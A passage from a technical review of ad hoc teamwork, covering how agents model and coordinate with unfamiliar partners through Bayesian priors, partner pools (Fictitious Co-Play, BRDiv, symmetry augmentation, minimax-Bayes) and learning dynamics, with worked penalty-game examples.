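Because the counts can grow without limit, the model has infinitely many states, so the agent can't solve it exactly. Oliehoek and Amato's program instead simulates many possible futures from the current beliefs and picks the action that does best on average. To save time, it draws one set of probabilities at the start of each simulation and keeps it until the end. Oliehoek and Amato prove that the estimated values still converge to nearly optimal ones.

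### The tiger and grid experiments

Oliehoek and Amato tested the method on the tiger problem with shared rewards and on a grid of four squares, where two agents earn a reward only while they are in the same square. The agent played 250 episodes with each partner and kept its counts from one episode to the next.

| Task | Partner | Partner's policy | Best possible value | Value after 250 episodes |
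|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, 3 steps | listens until it hears the same side twice in a row | known | 5.19 | near the best |
| Tiger, 3 steps | always listens | unknown | −0.28 | near the best |
| Grid, 5 steps | goes to the top-left square and stays | known | 1.94 | not close |
| Grid, 5 steps | goes to the top-left square and stays | unknown | 1.94 | not close |

In the first tiger experiment, the agent knew its partner's policy but had to learn how reliable the sounds were. In the second, it had to learn both the policy and the reliability of the sounds. At first, it listened at every step, which earns −6 per episode. We can't compare the values from the two experiments to measure how much the agent loses by not knowing the policy, because its partner was different in each.

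The best response to both partners is to listen twice, open the door away from the sound if the two sounds agree, and otherwise listen again. With the rewards given earlier for Dec-Tiger, this policy earns 5.19 with the first partner and −0.28 with the second. By Rahman and colleagues' criterion, the difference between the partners is superficial. The tiger experiments therefore show that the agent can learn a good policy from noisy observations, but not that it can tell apart partners that need different responses.

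The grid is closer to the penalty game, since the agents can meet in any of the four squares and earn nothing while they are in different ones. The agent began with reliable information about its own movements and almost none about its partner. It learned faster when it knew the partner's policy, but 250 episodes were not enough in either case, even though the partner always went to the same corner. These results are averages over only ten runs. More computation might have helped, since the program ran 2,000 simulations per decision, compared with 10,000 in the first tiger experiment.

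### Ten safe rounds in the penalty game

The penalty game has no hidden state of the world, so the arithmetic is simple. Suppose that the agent knows the payoffs, sees what its partner does and starts with one count on each of the partner's actions. The partner always plays a0. After n rounds the counts are n + 1, 1 and 1, and the agent expects

- from a0: (10(n + 1) − 100) / (n + 3)
- from a1: 2 / (n + 3)
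- from a2: (10 − 100(n + 1)) / (n + 3)

| Round | Probability of a0 | Probability of a2 | Expected from a0 | Expected from a1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | −30 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | −20 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 75% | 12.5% | −5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 83% | 8.3% | 0 | 0.17 |
| 11 | 85% | 7.7% | 0.77 | 0.15 |

An agent that maximises each round's expected reward plays a1 for ten rounds and switches to a0 in round 11. It earns nothing in those ten rounds. If it had known its partner, it would have earned 100.

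The delay before the agent switches depends on the penalty k and the starting counts. With k = −20, the agent switches in round 3. With k = −100 and starting counts of 0.1 instead of 1, it switches in round 2, after seeing a0 once. Switching that early would be good with this partner but dangerous with one that chooses at random, because a0 would then earn −30 on average. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) prepares an agent for the worst starting beliefs about its partners. The next section discusses where such beliefs should come from.

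### When information is worth paying for

An agent might do better by giving up some reward now to learn about its partner. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier build this into the value of an action. When the agent plays the same game repeatedly and knows the payoffs, their equations reduce to

Q(a₁, b) = Σ Pr(a₂ | b) × [R(a₁, a₂) + γV(b′)]

where b is the agent's current belief, b′ is its belief after seeing the result of the round, and V(b) is the highest Q available in b. The first term in the brackets is the immediate reward. The second includes the benefit of choosing better later because of what the agent has learned.

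In the ten-round example, playing safe in every round is still the best plan given the agent's beliefs, even if the agent looks far ahead. The agent sees its partner's action whatever it plays itself, and it believes that the partner does not react to what it does. Every action therefore gives the same information, and the second term is the same for all three actions.

The result is different if the agent sees only its reward. When it plays a1, it gets 0 whether the partner chose a0 or a2. When it plays a0, it can identify the partner's action from the reward of 10, 0 or −100. Suppose the agent believes its partner always plays the same action, with each of the three equally likely. If it tries a0 in the first round, it loses 30 on average but learns which action its partner plays. In every later round it then earns 10 if that action is a0 or a2, and 2 if it is a1, for an average of 7.33.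 If it always plays a1, it averages 0.67 per round.

With a discount factor γ of 0.95, trying a0 immediately has an expected total reward of about 109, compared with 13 for always playing a1. With γ = 0.75, the totals are −8 and 2.7, so the agent should always play a1. Trying a0 immediately becomes the better choice when γ is above about 0.82.

Information can also be valuable if the agent doesn't know the payoffs, or if its own choices influence what the partner does later. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier's general model covers both cases, but solving it exactly takes too much computation for most tasks. They test two approximations. One looks one step ahead and assumes the agent's beliefs stay fixed after that. The other estimates how much the agent would gain from learning an action's true value. This gain is positive only if the information would change the agent's choice, because the action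 that currently looks best turns out to be worse than the second-best, or because another action turns out to be better than the current best.

In experiments on the penalty game, two agents of the same kind learned together, with noisy rewards that they did not know beforehand. Each agent predicted its partner's actions from the frequency of its past actions. With k = −20 and γ = 0.95, agents using the second approximation settled on an optimal pair in 25 of 30 runs, and agents that looked one step ahead did so in 14. Three methods that favour actions with a high possible payoff reached an optimal pair in almost every run, but the penalties on the way were large enough to make their total discounted reward lower. WoLF-PHC, a general learning method without this bias, reached an optimal pair every time, and it also earned more than the second approximation when γ was 0.75.

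With k = −100, Chalkiadakis and Boutilier gave some of the Bayesian agents good initial information about the rewards. These agents settled on the inferior a1 pair in 22 of 30 runs with one-step lookahead and in 23 with the other approximation. They still accumulated much more discounted reward than WoLF-PHC, which reached an optimal pair in every run but lost a lot of reward before doing so. An evaluation based only on the final joint action would have ranked WoLF-PHC higher.

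Patience had a clearer effect in a longer task called Chain World. The agents earn 10 if they both choose the same action in five successive states. At any point, they can instead both choose the other action, which earns them 2 and sends them back to the start. Agents using the second approximation found the optimal policy in 7 of 30 runs with γ = 0.99 and in 3 with γ = 0.75.

These results support weighing the reward that agents may lose by exploring, but they don't show how much the agents gained from learning about their partners. The agents were also learning about the rewards at the same time. They predicted each other's actions only from how often each action had been chosen before, so they could not plan to draw a partner towards a better action.

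### How much a wrong partner model can cost

An agent that learns its partner's policy will usually get it slightly wrong. Oliehoek and Amato give a bound on the cost. Take two partner policies with the same internal states, and let ε be the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any action. For any policy of the agent with t steps to go, the values it earns with the two partners differ by at most

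ε × |A₂| × (γ − γᵗ) × Rmax / (1 − γ)²

where |A₂| is the number of actions the partner has and Rmax is the largest reward or penalty in absolute terms. An agent that plans for one of these partners and meets the other therefore gets at most this much less than it expected. The factor (1 − γ)² makes the bound large because an error at one step can affect the rewards at every later step.

In the penalty game with k = −100, a partner that always plays a0 and one that always plays a2 differ by ε = 1. With three actions, a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of up to 100 in size and no final step, the bound is

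1 × 3 × 0.9 × 100 / 0.01 = 27,000

But if every reward lies between −100 and 100, the total discounted reward lies between −1,000 and 1,000. No two values can differ by more than 2,000, so the bound is uninformative for these partners. An agent that always plays a0 earns 100 in total with the first partner and −1,000 with the second, a difference of 1,100.

With these numbers, the bound falls below 2,000 only if ε is less than about 0.074, and even then it is loose. If the partner plays a0 99% of the time and a2 otherwise, ε is 0.01 and the bound is 270, while an agent that always plays a0 loses only 11. The bound can reassure a designer whose model of the partner is nearly right, but it does not protect an agent that has prepared for the wrong joint solution.

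## Deciding which partners to expect

A subjective agent needs a belief about its partner before the two meet. In the previous section that belief came from a list of types, an assumption about level 0 or a set of starting counts, and each time the designer supplied it. This belief is the partner prior. In the penalty game with k = −100, it determines what the agent does in the first round:

| Partner prior | Expected from a0 | Expected from a1 | Expected from a2 | Choice |
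|---|---|---|---|---|
| a0 and a2 equally likely | −45 | 0 | −45 | a1 |
| a0 99%, a2 1% | 8.9 | 0 | −98.9 | a0 |
| a0 1%, a2 99% | −98.9 | 0 | 8.9 | a2 |

All three agents know the payoffs and maximise correctly. Under the subjective approach, the designer still chooses between the two joint solutions, but does so by writing the prior instead of by breaking a tie.

### Suiting every partner

The less a designer assumes about the partner, the more kinds of partner the agent has to suit, and the less it can coordinate with any of them at the first attempt. Suppose that two players have to say the same word, "heads" or "tails". If the partner is a person, the agent should say "heads", as 36 of Schelling's 42 respondents did. But if the partner could be any agent, then for every possible partner that says "heads" there is a mirror image that says "tails". If the prior gives the two equal probability,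 the agent matches its partner half the time whatever it says.

The argument doesn't apply to later attempts, because the agent can learn. It could start with a very broad prior that favours simple hypotheses and adapt to whichever partner it meets. Suppose that each hypothesis predicts the partner's choice between a0 and a2 with certainty, and that the agent always plays the action it thinks more likely. Every mistake then rules out hypotheses that held at least half of the remaining probability. If the true hypothesis started at one in a thousand, the agent can make at most nine mistakes. That is few in a long series of games, but in the penalty game nine clashes lose 900 points, as much as 90 coordinated rounds earn. A prior fitted to the partners the agent will actually meet avoids most of this loss.

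### The prior selection problem

When two designers work separately, each has to choose a prior, and the two priors have to be compatible. This is the prior selection problem. Before the first meeting there is little evidence and several priors may be reasonable, so coordinating the choice need not conflict with the principle that an agent should change its beliefs only when it gets evidence. In a neural network, the "prior" is a by-product of training, so the designers influence it even if they don't intend to.

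Different priors can do even more damage when the agents have different goals. Suppose that one agent threatens another and may have committed itself to carrying out the threat. The target would lose 20 by giving in and 100 if the threat were carried out, so it gives in only if it thinks a commitment is more than 20% likely. The threatener believes that the target puts this probability at 30%, so it commits itself and makes the threat. But the target puts it at 10% and refuses. The threatener then carries out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both. If both had used the same probability and known that they did, a committed agent would have made the threat only when the target was going to give in.

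Designers could agree on a rule for forming beliefs in such cases. For example, the agents could use the probability that best fits the data both have seen, according to a measure chosen in advance. Averaging the agents' reported probabilities would be less reliable, because the target gains by pretending to doubt the threat. Agents with a shared reward, as in the penalty game, have no reason to lie, but if they can exchange beliefs, they can just as easily agree to play a0.

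Only one of the agents has to know its partner. If the partner is certain to play a0 and the agent knows this, the pair earns 10 whatever the partner believes. Giving both agents complete beliefs about each other is harder, because their models of each other nest endlessly, as the previous section described. Game theorists usually solve this by giving both agents beliefs over the same list of possible worlds, which also specifies what each agent remembers, but the designers would then have to agree on that list.

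### When the true partner is missing

A list of types is a prior that gives zero probability to any type not on it. *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2014) examines when an agent can learn from such a list, assuming that it sees the state and all past actions. The paper first considers a partner whose true type is on the list and never changes. If no listed type starts at probability zero, multiplying probabilities, as in the previous section, eventually gives correct predictions. The agent may still not know which type it is playing with, since two types can behave identically in every situation that arises.

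Multiplication fails if the partner changes type. Suppose the list contains "always a0" and "always a2", and the partner switches between them at random. Once the partner has played both actions, each type has given probability zero to one of them, so both products are zero and the agent has no usable belief left. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy show that adding the probabilities instead of multiplying them fixes this, and the agent learns that each type occurs half the time.

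But addition can go wrong with a partner that never changes. Suppose the partner always plays a0, and the list contains "always a0" and "a0 or a2 at random". After n rounds the sums are n and n/2, so the agent gives the two types probabilities of two thirds and one third. It then expects a2 one time in six and values a0 at −8.3, so it plays a1 forever. With multiplication it would have switched to a0 in round 4. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy prove that addition gives the right probabilities if the types eventually stop randomising and stop choosing the same actions as one another. The designer therefore has to judge in advance how stable the partner is, as well as which types it may have.

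When the true type is missing, the result depends on how the list is wrong. In an example from Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, the agent has to choose the same action as a partner that alternates left, right, left, right. The agent considers two types, one that always plays right and one that repeats left, right, right. Both are wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict right at the second step, so the agent matches its partner by then. If the only type on its list is one that repeats right, left, the agent chooses the wrong action at every step and always expects to succeed at the next one. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy call a list critical if it can keep the agent failing in this way. In the penalty game, an agent that made the same mistake about a partner alternating between a0 and a2 would lose 100 in every round.

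They also compare the agent with an ideal one that always knows its partner's type, using tasks in which the only aim is to reach a final state.

| Guarantee | Condition |
|---|---|
| If the ideal agent has a chance of finishing, so does the real one | The list is not critical, and every action the agent picks really can lead to the end |
| If the ideal agent always finishes, so does the real one | The list is not critical, and the agent enters only states that the ideal agent might enter |
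| Both finish with the same probability, if later success counts in full | The list is not critical, and the agent picks only actions that the ideal agent might pick |
| Both are equally likely to finish within any given time | The two agents produce matching probabilities of moving from one group of equivalent states to another |

Existing software for checking probabilistic systems can verify the last condition. But the ideal agent's behaviour depends on the true types, so a designer can check a list only against partners they can already describe. The guarantees also concern whether the agent finishes the task, not its payoff, so an agent could meet them even after several clashes that lower its payoff. As a practical safeguard, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest adding to the list a model that learns from the partner's behaviour. If this model is certain to learn the true behaviour, the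 list eventually stops being critical.

### Self-play agents at several levels of skill

In large tasks, designers usually train a neural network with a pool of partners instead of writing types by hand. The network learns the policy with the highest average score over the pool, so the pool acts as the prior, and a partner included twice gets twice the weight. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) explicitly treats the pool as an estimate of an unknown distribution of human policies.

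Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, build the pool from self-play agents. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has four steps:

1. Train 32 agents in self-play, each with a different random seed.
2. Save three versions of each agent: before training, when it reaches half its final reward, and at the end.
3. Freeze all 96 versions, so that they can no longer learn.
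4. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from this pool.

The seeds are meant to supply different conventions, and the earlier versions supply different levels of skill. Because the partners are frozen, the new agent has to adapt to them.

Strouse and colleagues tested the method in a version of Overcooked with five kitchens. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per episode when the agent played with partners it had not trained with.

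| Test partner | Full method | Without earlier versions | With varied networks | With varied networks, without earlier versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| New self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Without the earlier versions, the pool still contains 32 independently trained agents, but the score with the human imitation falls by more than half. Different seeds were not enough, and the agent also needed practice with weak partners. This fits the earlier finding that the original Overcooked kitchens test how agents handle unfamiliar situations more than how they choose between conventions. The full method also did better than an agent trained with a model of human play. Strouse and colleagues report the same ranking in an online study with 114 human participants.

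The method assumes that future partners resemble agents from the same training program, whether fully or partly trained, and that each convention is as common among them as among the program's runs. In the penalty game with k = −100, basic self-play nearly always ends at a1, so the pool would contain hardly any partners that reliably play a0 or a2, and the new agent would get little practice in following such partners. A better training program might supply 16 of each. The agent would then play safe in the first round and, if it can remember what its partner did, follow that partner from the second round on.

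One way to fix a narrow pool of partners is to add variety. Maximum Entropy Population-based Training, which *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* describes as a variant of Fictitious Co-Play, does this by rewarding the pool for being less predictable as a group, though its partners may still all need the same response.

### Partners that need different responses

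Rahman and colleagues therefore generate partners by looking at what each one requires of the agent. They call the method best-response diversity, or BRDiv:

1. Create K partner policies and a response policy for each.
2. Let each partner play with its own response and with the responses made for other partners.
3. Train a network to estimate the value C(i, j) of pairing partner i with the response made for partner j.
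4. Change all the policies so as to raise the values of matched pairs and lower those of mismatched pairs.
5. Repeat from step 2, then train the agent with the finished partners.

The quantity that step 4 increases is

BRDiv = Σ C(i, i) + Σ [C(i, i) − C(i, j)] + Σ [C(i, i) − C(j, i)]

where the first sum runs over all partners and the other two over all pairs with i different from j. In the penalty game with K = 2, two partners that both play a0 score 20, one that plays a0 and one that plays a1 score 36, and one that plays a0 and one that plays a2 score 460. The method thus finds the two incompatible solutions without anyone pointing them out.

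With K = 3, the formula gives a score of 910 to two partners that play a0 and one that plays a2, but only 510 to one partner for each of a0, a1 and a2. The score rises with the losses from mismatches, and a mismatch with a partner that plays the safe action, a1, loses little. With the higher-scoring set, the agent would never practise with a safe partner, and a0 would count twice as much as a2 for no good reason.

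Rahman and colleagues tested BRDiv in three small tasks. In the simplest, two agents have to meet in a corner of a 5 × 5 grid. Two corners give a reward of 1 and the other two give 0.75. For each corner, BRDiv produced a partner that heads there. Other methods, which reward partners for moving differently or being easy to tell apart, sometimes produced several partners that went to the same corner by different routes. In a foraging task with three objects, BRDiv found a partner for each of the six possible orders of collecting them. In these two tasks, agents trained with BRDiv partners got the highest rewards with nearly all the competent partners they hadn't trained with. Across training runs, the diversity score correlated with the agent's later reward at 0.77 in the first task and 0.80 in the second.

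BRDiv did less well on the third task, a simple kitchen. Its partners were efficient, finishing in 17 to 20 steps with their matched responses. Some rival methods produced clumsy partners that put items down and picked them up again, and a few pairs needed more than 200 steps. Agents trained with clumsy partners learned to finish the work alone, so they did better when a stranger could do only part of the job.

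Rahman and colleagues argue that such weak partners are rare in realistic applications, where a designer can normally expect teammates to reach a certain standard. Strouse and colleagues' results are evidence against relying on this when the partners are people, since practice with weak partners more than doubled the score with a model that imitates human players. Each method supplies partners that the other lacks, so a designer could combine them by adding earlier versions of the BRDiv partners to the pool.

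### Relabelled copies of known partners

If the task has known symmetries, a designer can multiply a small pool without training more partners. Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, do this as follows:

1. Draw a partner from the pool and a symmetry of the task, such as an exchange of two colours.
2. Translate the agent's observations with the symmetry before the agent sees them.
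3. Translate the agent's action back before carrying it out.
4. Update the agent's policy, and draw again for the next episode.

The agent sees the colours swapped, so its partner appears to have swapped conventions, although the partner's program has not changed. Other-play uses the same translation for a different purpose. It pairs the agent with a copy of itself that is still learning, so that the two learn to avoid arbitrary conventions. The partners here are fixed and already have conventions, so the agent learns to recognise and follow them.

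A game with ten levers and two rounds illustrates the benefit of relabelling. The players earn 1 in each round if they pull the same lever, and they see each other's first choice before the second round. The training pool contains five partners. Each always pulls one lever, and no two share a lever. An ordinary agent learns to guess among the five levers and then copy its partner, which earns 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 on average. When it meets ten partners, one for each lever, its average falls to 0.6 because it earns nothing with the five unfamiliar ones. An agent trained with relabelling guesses among all ten levers in the first round but can copy any of them in the second, so it averages 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 both in training and with new partners.

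In Hanabi, Hammond and colleagues trained agents with pools of partners from two self-play methods, SAD and independent Q-learning, and tested them with held-out members of the same population. Scores are out of 25, given first for ordinary training and then for training with relabelled colours.

| Partners in the training pool | SAD | Independent Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| One | 8.15 / 9.12 | 11.52 / 11.84 |
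| Six | 13.09 / 15.40 | 15.04 / 16.08 |
| All but two | 14.69 / 16.34 | 15.34 / 15.95 |

Agents trained with six SAD partners and relabelling did better than agents trained with eleven partners and no relabelling. But relabelling made agents trained with SAD partners do worse with partners trained by off-belief learning. Hammond and colleagues suggest that a main reason is a lack of colour hints. The off-belief partners need to know the colour of about 65% of the cards they play, but the agents had learned to give few colour hints because these could mean anything to a relabelled partner. When the training pool consisted of other-play agents, which treat all colours alike, relabelling made no significant difference.

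The method assumes that every relabelled version of a convention is equally likely. For "heads" and "tails", this ignores the fact that most people say "heads". How much this matters depends on how long the agents play. Suppose the only known partner in the penalty game always plays a0. An ordinary agent learns to play a0 in every round, while an agent trained with relabelling plays a1 once and then copies its partner. If the real partner plays a0, the agent trained with relabelling scores 10 points less in total than the ordinary agent. If the partner plays a2, the ordinary agent loses 100 points in every round. Over T rounds, relabelling is better when the probability of meeting an a2 partner is above 1/(11T). This threshold is 9% for one round and less than 1% for ten.

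### Recognising a team from the past

*RecBayes* makes a stronger assumption, since the agent must have met the team before. The method has these steps:

1. For each known combination of team and task, train a policy for working with it, and record the agent's own actions and observations.
2. Train a recurrent network, which can remember earlier inputs, to identify the combination from such a record.
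3. When the agent joins a team, use the network to update the probability of each combination after every step.
4. Choose actions by mixing the trained policies in proportion to these probabilities.

The tests used foraging and hunting tasks on grids of up to 10 × 10 squares. Each team followed one of three strategies, and the tasks differed in the side from which each member had to approach a target. The network eventually identified every combination of team and task correctly. In the larger foraging test, when the agent had to identify both the team and the task, the two versions of *RecBayes* finished in 37 and 35 steps on average. Agents that knew the combination from the start needed 27 and 19, an original team member 10, and an agent acting at random 339. The paper rescales these results so that the random agent scores 0 and the original member 1. Both versions of *RecBayes* score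 0.92, which the paper counts as nearly optimal, although they took more than three times as many steps as the original member.

Mixing policies works in these tasks because a wrong move mostly wastes time, but it would be a mistake in the penalty game. If the agent knows one team that plays a0 and another that plays a2, neither of its trained policies plays a1. An agent that is 90% sure its partner will play a0 would still play a2 one time in ten. If its probabilities are right, it would match its partner 82% of the time and average −9.8. An agent that used the same probabilities to calculate each action's expected reward would choose a1 and earn 0.

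### The worst-case prior

All these methods fix the pool and how often each partner appears. The minimax-Bayes method instead chooses the frequencies that are worst for the agent. It comes from research on training a single agent across many environments. Once a partner's policy is fixed, each partner amounts to a different environment, so methods for choosing training environments can also choose partners. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* mentions methods that give an agent more practice where its predictions are poor, or that avoid environments where no agent could succeed. Its own procedure is:

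1. Start with equal weights on all partners in the pool.
2. Measure the agent's score with each partner.
3. Shift weight towards the partners with which the agent does worst.
4. Improve the agent's policy for the new weights, and repeat from step 2.

The worst partner can be the one with whom the agent has the lowest score or the highest regret, which is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score with that partner. If the pool contains a partner that nobody can work with, a method based on scores may put all the weight on that partner, and the agent learns nothing. A method based on regret avoids this, because regret is low when no agent could have scored higher. But calculating regret requires a best response to every partner.

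With enough training, the resulting policy maximizes its lowest score across the partners in the pool. With a new partner that behaves almost like one in the pool, the guaranteed score is lower by a margin that grows with the square of the number of steps. The result guarantees little with a partner that follows an unfamiliar convention.

The method did well in two Overcooked kitchens, with a pool of ten partners. The table shows the average score and then the worst for each of three groups of partners. These are the partners in the pool, new partners generated in the same way, and partners from Melting Pot, a public collection of tests.

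| Training weights | Partners in the pool | New partners | Melting Pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case by score | 267 / 225 | 196 / 66 | 274 / 225 |
| Worst case by regret | 232 / 144 | 172 / 65 | 207 / 149 |
| Equal weights | 210 / 97 | 151 / 34 | 172 / 106 |
| Self-play only | 125 / 16 | 117 / 7 | 101 / 29 |

Both worst-case methods had a higher average score over the pool than training with equal weights, even though equal weighting is meant to maximize that average. This can happen only if training with equal weights stopped short of the best policy. Shifting the weights probably helped by giving the agent more practice where it had the most to learn. The experiment is therefore better evidence that shifting the weights improves training than that a designer should expect the worst partners.

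A smaller experiment avoids this problem because the researchers could calculate everything exactly. The agent played three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Over the nine partners in the pool, the equal-weights policy had an average score of 8.54 and a worst score of 2.00, while the policy for the worst case by score had an average of 7.69 and a worst score of 3.00. With 512 new partners that resembled those in the pool, the worst-case policy did better on both measures, with an average of 8.34 and a worst score of 3.00, compared with 8.07 and 2.48 for equal weights. But the worst-case policy was optimized almost entirely for a partner that always defects, and the agent had not learned how to respond to one that cooperates. Its largest regret with the new partners was 9.00, compared with 5.63 for equal weights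 and 4.35 for the method based on regret.

### Average or worst case

The case for averaging is that some partners are more likely than others, and an agent that ignores this gives up reward. If 99% of partners play a0, playing a0 in the penalty game earns 8.9 on average. A worst-case agent plays a1 and earns 0 if its pool contains both a partner that plays a0 and one that plays a2, however rare either is.

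The argument against averaging is that equal weights over a pool rarely reflect a considered estimate. If the pool has nine a0 partners and one a2 partner, the agent should play a1. With eleven a0 partners it should play a0, because the share of a0 rises from 90% to just under 92% and passes the threshold of 10/11. Two extra training runs would therefore change the agent's behaviour, even though they would give the designer no information about the partners it will meet.

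*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* points to a compromise in which the agent starts from an estimated prior and considers only the worst case close to it. If the estimate for a0 is 95% and could be 3 points too high, a0 still earns at least 1.2 on average and is the better choice. If it could be 5 points too high, the agent should play a1.

This seems the most sensible option when mistakes are serious, because it makes the designer state how reliable the estimate is. Suppose the designer has watched a random sample of future partners, and all of them played a0. If an agent that maximises the average starts from one count each for a0 and a2, ten such partners are enough for it to play a0. A designer who wants 95% confidence that fewer than one partner in eleven plays a2 needs to watch 32.

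## What happens when the partner is learning too

The counting agent plays safe for ten rounds before it follows an a0 partner, and it benefits from having a partner that never changes. If the partner also learns, each agent changes the behaviour that the other is trying to predict.

### Planners and learners in the penalty game

Suppose two agents play the penalty game with k = −100 for 30 rounds, and each sees the other's action after every round. A planner plays its half of one joint solution throughout. A counting learner starts with one count on each of its partner's actions, as before.

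| Pair | What they play | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two planners that both chose a0 | a0 and a0 in every round | 300 |
| Two planners that chose a0 and a2 | a clash in every round | −3,000 |
| A planner that chose a0 and a counting learner | the learner plays a1 for ten rounds, then a0 | 200 |
| Two counting learners | a1 and a1 in every round | 60 |

Both learners start with the safe action, a1, because they know nothing about each other, and they keep playing it throughout. Every round gives each learner more evidence that its partner plays a1, and before the last round each expects a1 with a probability of 94%. This prediction is correct, but only because both began cautiously. Neither finds out that its partner would have followed if it had switched to a0.

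A learner therefore does better with a planner than with another learner. If two designers both build planners that break the tie at random, the pair averages −1,350. If only one of them builds a planner, the pair earns 200, and if neither does, it earns 60. Each designer would like to choose the approach that the other didn't, but they have no contact, so a designer should build a learner unless the probability that the other builds a planner is below about 8%.

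An agent that knew its partner was counting could lead it to a0. The agent would give up 2 points in each of the first ten rounds and gain 8 in each later one, so its total would be higher in games of 13 rounds or more. A counting learner can't plan this, because it assumes its own actions have no effect on what its partner does later. If both agents try to lead, one towards a0 and the other towards a2, they lose 100 in every round until one gives way.

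Strong starting beliefs can have the same effect as deliberate leading. A learner that starts with 20 counts on a0 and one on each other action plays a0 from the beginning, and an ordinary learner joins it in round 11. But if its partner starts with 20 counts on a2, they clash in the first round. The clash makes a1 look better to both, so they play it for the remaining 29 rounds and finish with a total of −42.

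### Agents that keep changing places

In a pure matching game, two agents each choose heads or tails, earning 1 if they match and losing 1 if they don't. Suppose each copies its partner's last move, which is the best response if the partner repeats that move. If one starts with heads and the other with tails, both switch every round and never match. This way of responding goes back to the economist Cournot, and *Belief Learning*, a survey article, describes it as the earliest example of learning from a forecast of the opponent's behaviour. In the penalty game, two copying agents that start with a0 and a2 lose 3,000 over 30 rounds, as much as two planners that never adapt.

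Counting all of a partner's past moves helps if the agents sometimes reach a tie. Boutilier describes learners that start with one count on each of two actions and toss a coin when both look equally good. If they match in the first round, they stay together. Otherwise each has counts of 1 and 2, so both switch and fail again. Their counts are then 2 and 2, and they can toss again. Because they get a new chance every second round, only about 3% of pairs are still mismatched after ten rounds.

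Small differences can remove most of these chances. In one of Boutilier's examples, a match is worth 4, one kind of mismatch 1 and the other 0. The agents don't reach a tie until round 6, and after that they reach one only every seventh round. If their starting counts differ, they may never reach one. In the pure matching game, if one agent starts with counts of 1 for heads and 1.5 for tails, and the other with the reverse, both switch actions every round and never match. Yet each comes to believe, correctly, that its partner plays heads half the time, and so expects to match in half of the rounds.

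Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, traces such failures to each agent's naive belief that its partner ignores the past, even though the agent itself uses the past.

The problem can also get worse when actions are more reliable. Boutilier considers agents that see only where they both end up and whose actions sometimes fail. With a failure rate of 10%, an agent that sees its partner on the right is 90% sure that the partner meant to go there, so it adds 0.9 to its count for right and 0.1 to its count for left. After a mismatch, both agents switch, as before. But the second update depends on their new beliefs, so it leaves the counts at about 1.94 and 2.06 instead of equal. The agents will keep choosing different sides until an action fails by chance, and Boutilier found that they coordinated more slowly when failures were rarer.

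Letting the agents randomise between actions that look almost equally good helped slightly. In this example, it worked better to ignore current beliefs when updating and always add 0.9 and 0.1 to the counts. Both counts are then exactly 2 after the second mismatch, so the agents can choose at random again.

### When Bayesian learners approach an equilibrium

Instead of just counting, a more sophisticated agent might allow for a partner that reacts. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies agents that play the same game forever. Each agent knows its own payoffs and starts with a belief about the other's policy for the entire repeated game. It updates this belief with Bayes' rule and maximises its expected discounted reward. The agents need not share a reward.

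The result depends on a condition called absolute continuity. Let E be any set of endless histories of the game. The condition is

if Pr(E | both agents' true policies) > 0, then Pr(E | the agent's own policy and its belief about the partner) > 0

and it must hold for every E. An agent meets it if its belief contains a grain of truth, which means that

belief = ε × (the partner's true policy) + (1 − ε) × (any other policies)

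for some ε above zero, however small.

If both agents meet the condition, then for any number of rounds ahead and any margin of error, each agent's forecasts for that many rounds eventually stay within the margin. Kalai and Lehrer prove that play then comes to resemble an equilibrium of the repeated game. The agents may still be wrong about how their partner would respond to actions that neither takes.

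Under this result, the agents can reach an equilibrium that is not the best one. Suppose that both agents in the penalty game assign probability one third to each of three kinds of partner, "always a0", "always a1" and "always a2". Both play a1, and after one round each is certain that the other always will. Their beliefs allowed for what happened, so the theorem applies, and they have reached an equilibrium worth 2 per round. If both had started 95% sure of "always a0", with the rest divided equally, they would have played a0 and earned 10 per round. The theorem applies in both cases, so the priors alone determine which equilibrium they reach.

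Now suppose that one agent is 95% sure that its partner always plays a0, and the other is 95% sure that its partner always plays a2. They clash in the first round. Each concludes that its partner always plays the action it has just seen, so both switch and clash again. Each agent has now seen its partner play two different actions, which none of its three hypotheses allows. Absolute continuity fails because the agents considered only partners that never change their action, but both agents changed theirs after one round.

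An agent can learn to predict its partner without meeting the absolute continuity condition. The two counting learners do this when both play a1 in every round. At the start, each assigns a probability of 2/((n + 1)(n + 2)) to its partner playing a1 in the first n rounds, which is one third for one round and 0.2% for thirty. Each assigns zero probability to an endless run of a1, so the condition fails, but their forecasts for the next few rounds still become increasingly accurate.

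### Why the condition is hard to meet

No prior covers every possible partner, so a designer cannot use one to guarantee that Kalai and Lehrer's condition holds. For any method of predicting whether a partner will go left or right, there is a possible partner that goes left whenever the method gives left a probability of at most one half, and right otherwise. With that partner, the method's probability is off by at least one half in every round. The designer can only choose a set of policies that the agent will be able to predict, and hope that the partner's policy is in that set.

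Nachbar asks when one set of policies can serve both agents. He has two requirements:

- Prediction: whenever both agents follow policies from the set, each learns to predict how play will continue.
- Optimisation: the set contains a best response to each agent's belief.

If a set meets both requirements, the agents can choose their policies from it, and Kalai and Lehrer's result leads them towards an equilibrium. A set that contains nothing but one equilibrium would do, but then the designer has assumed the very thing that learning was supposed to explain. Nachbar therefore considers only neutral sets, which have five properties:

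1. The set does not depend on the payoffs.
2. It treats both agents alike, and all actions alike apart from their names.
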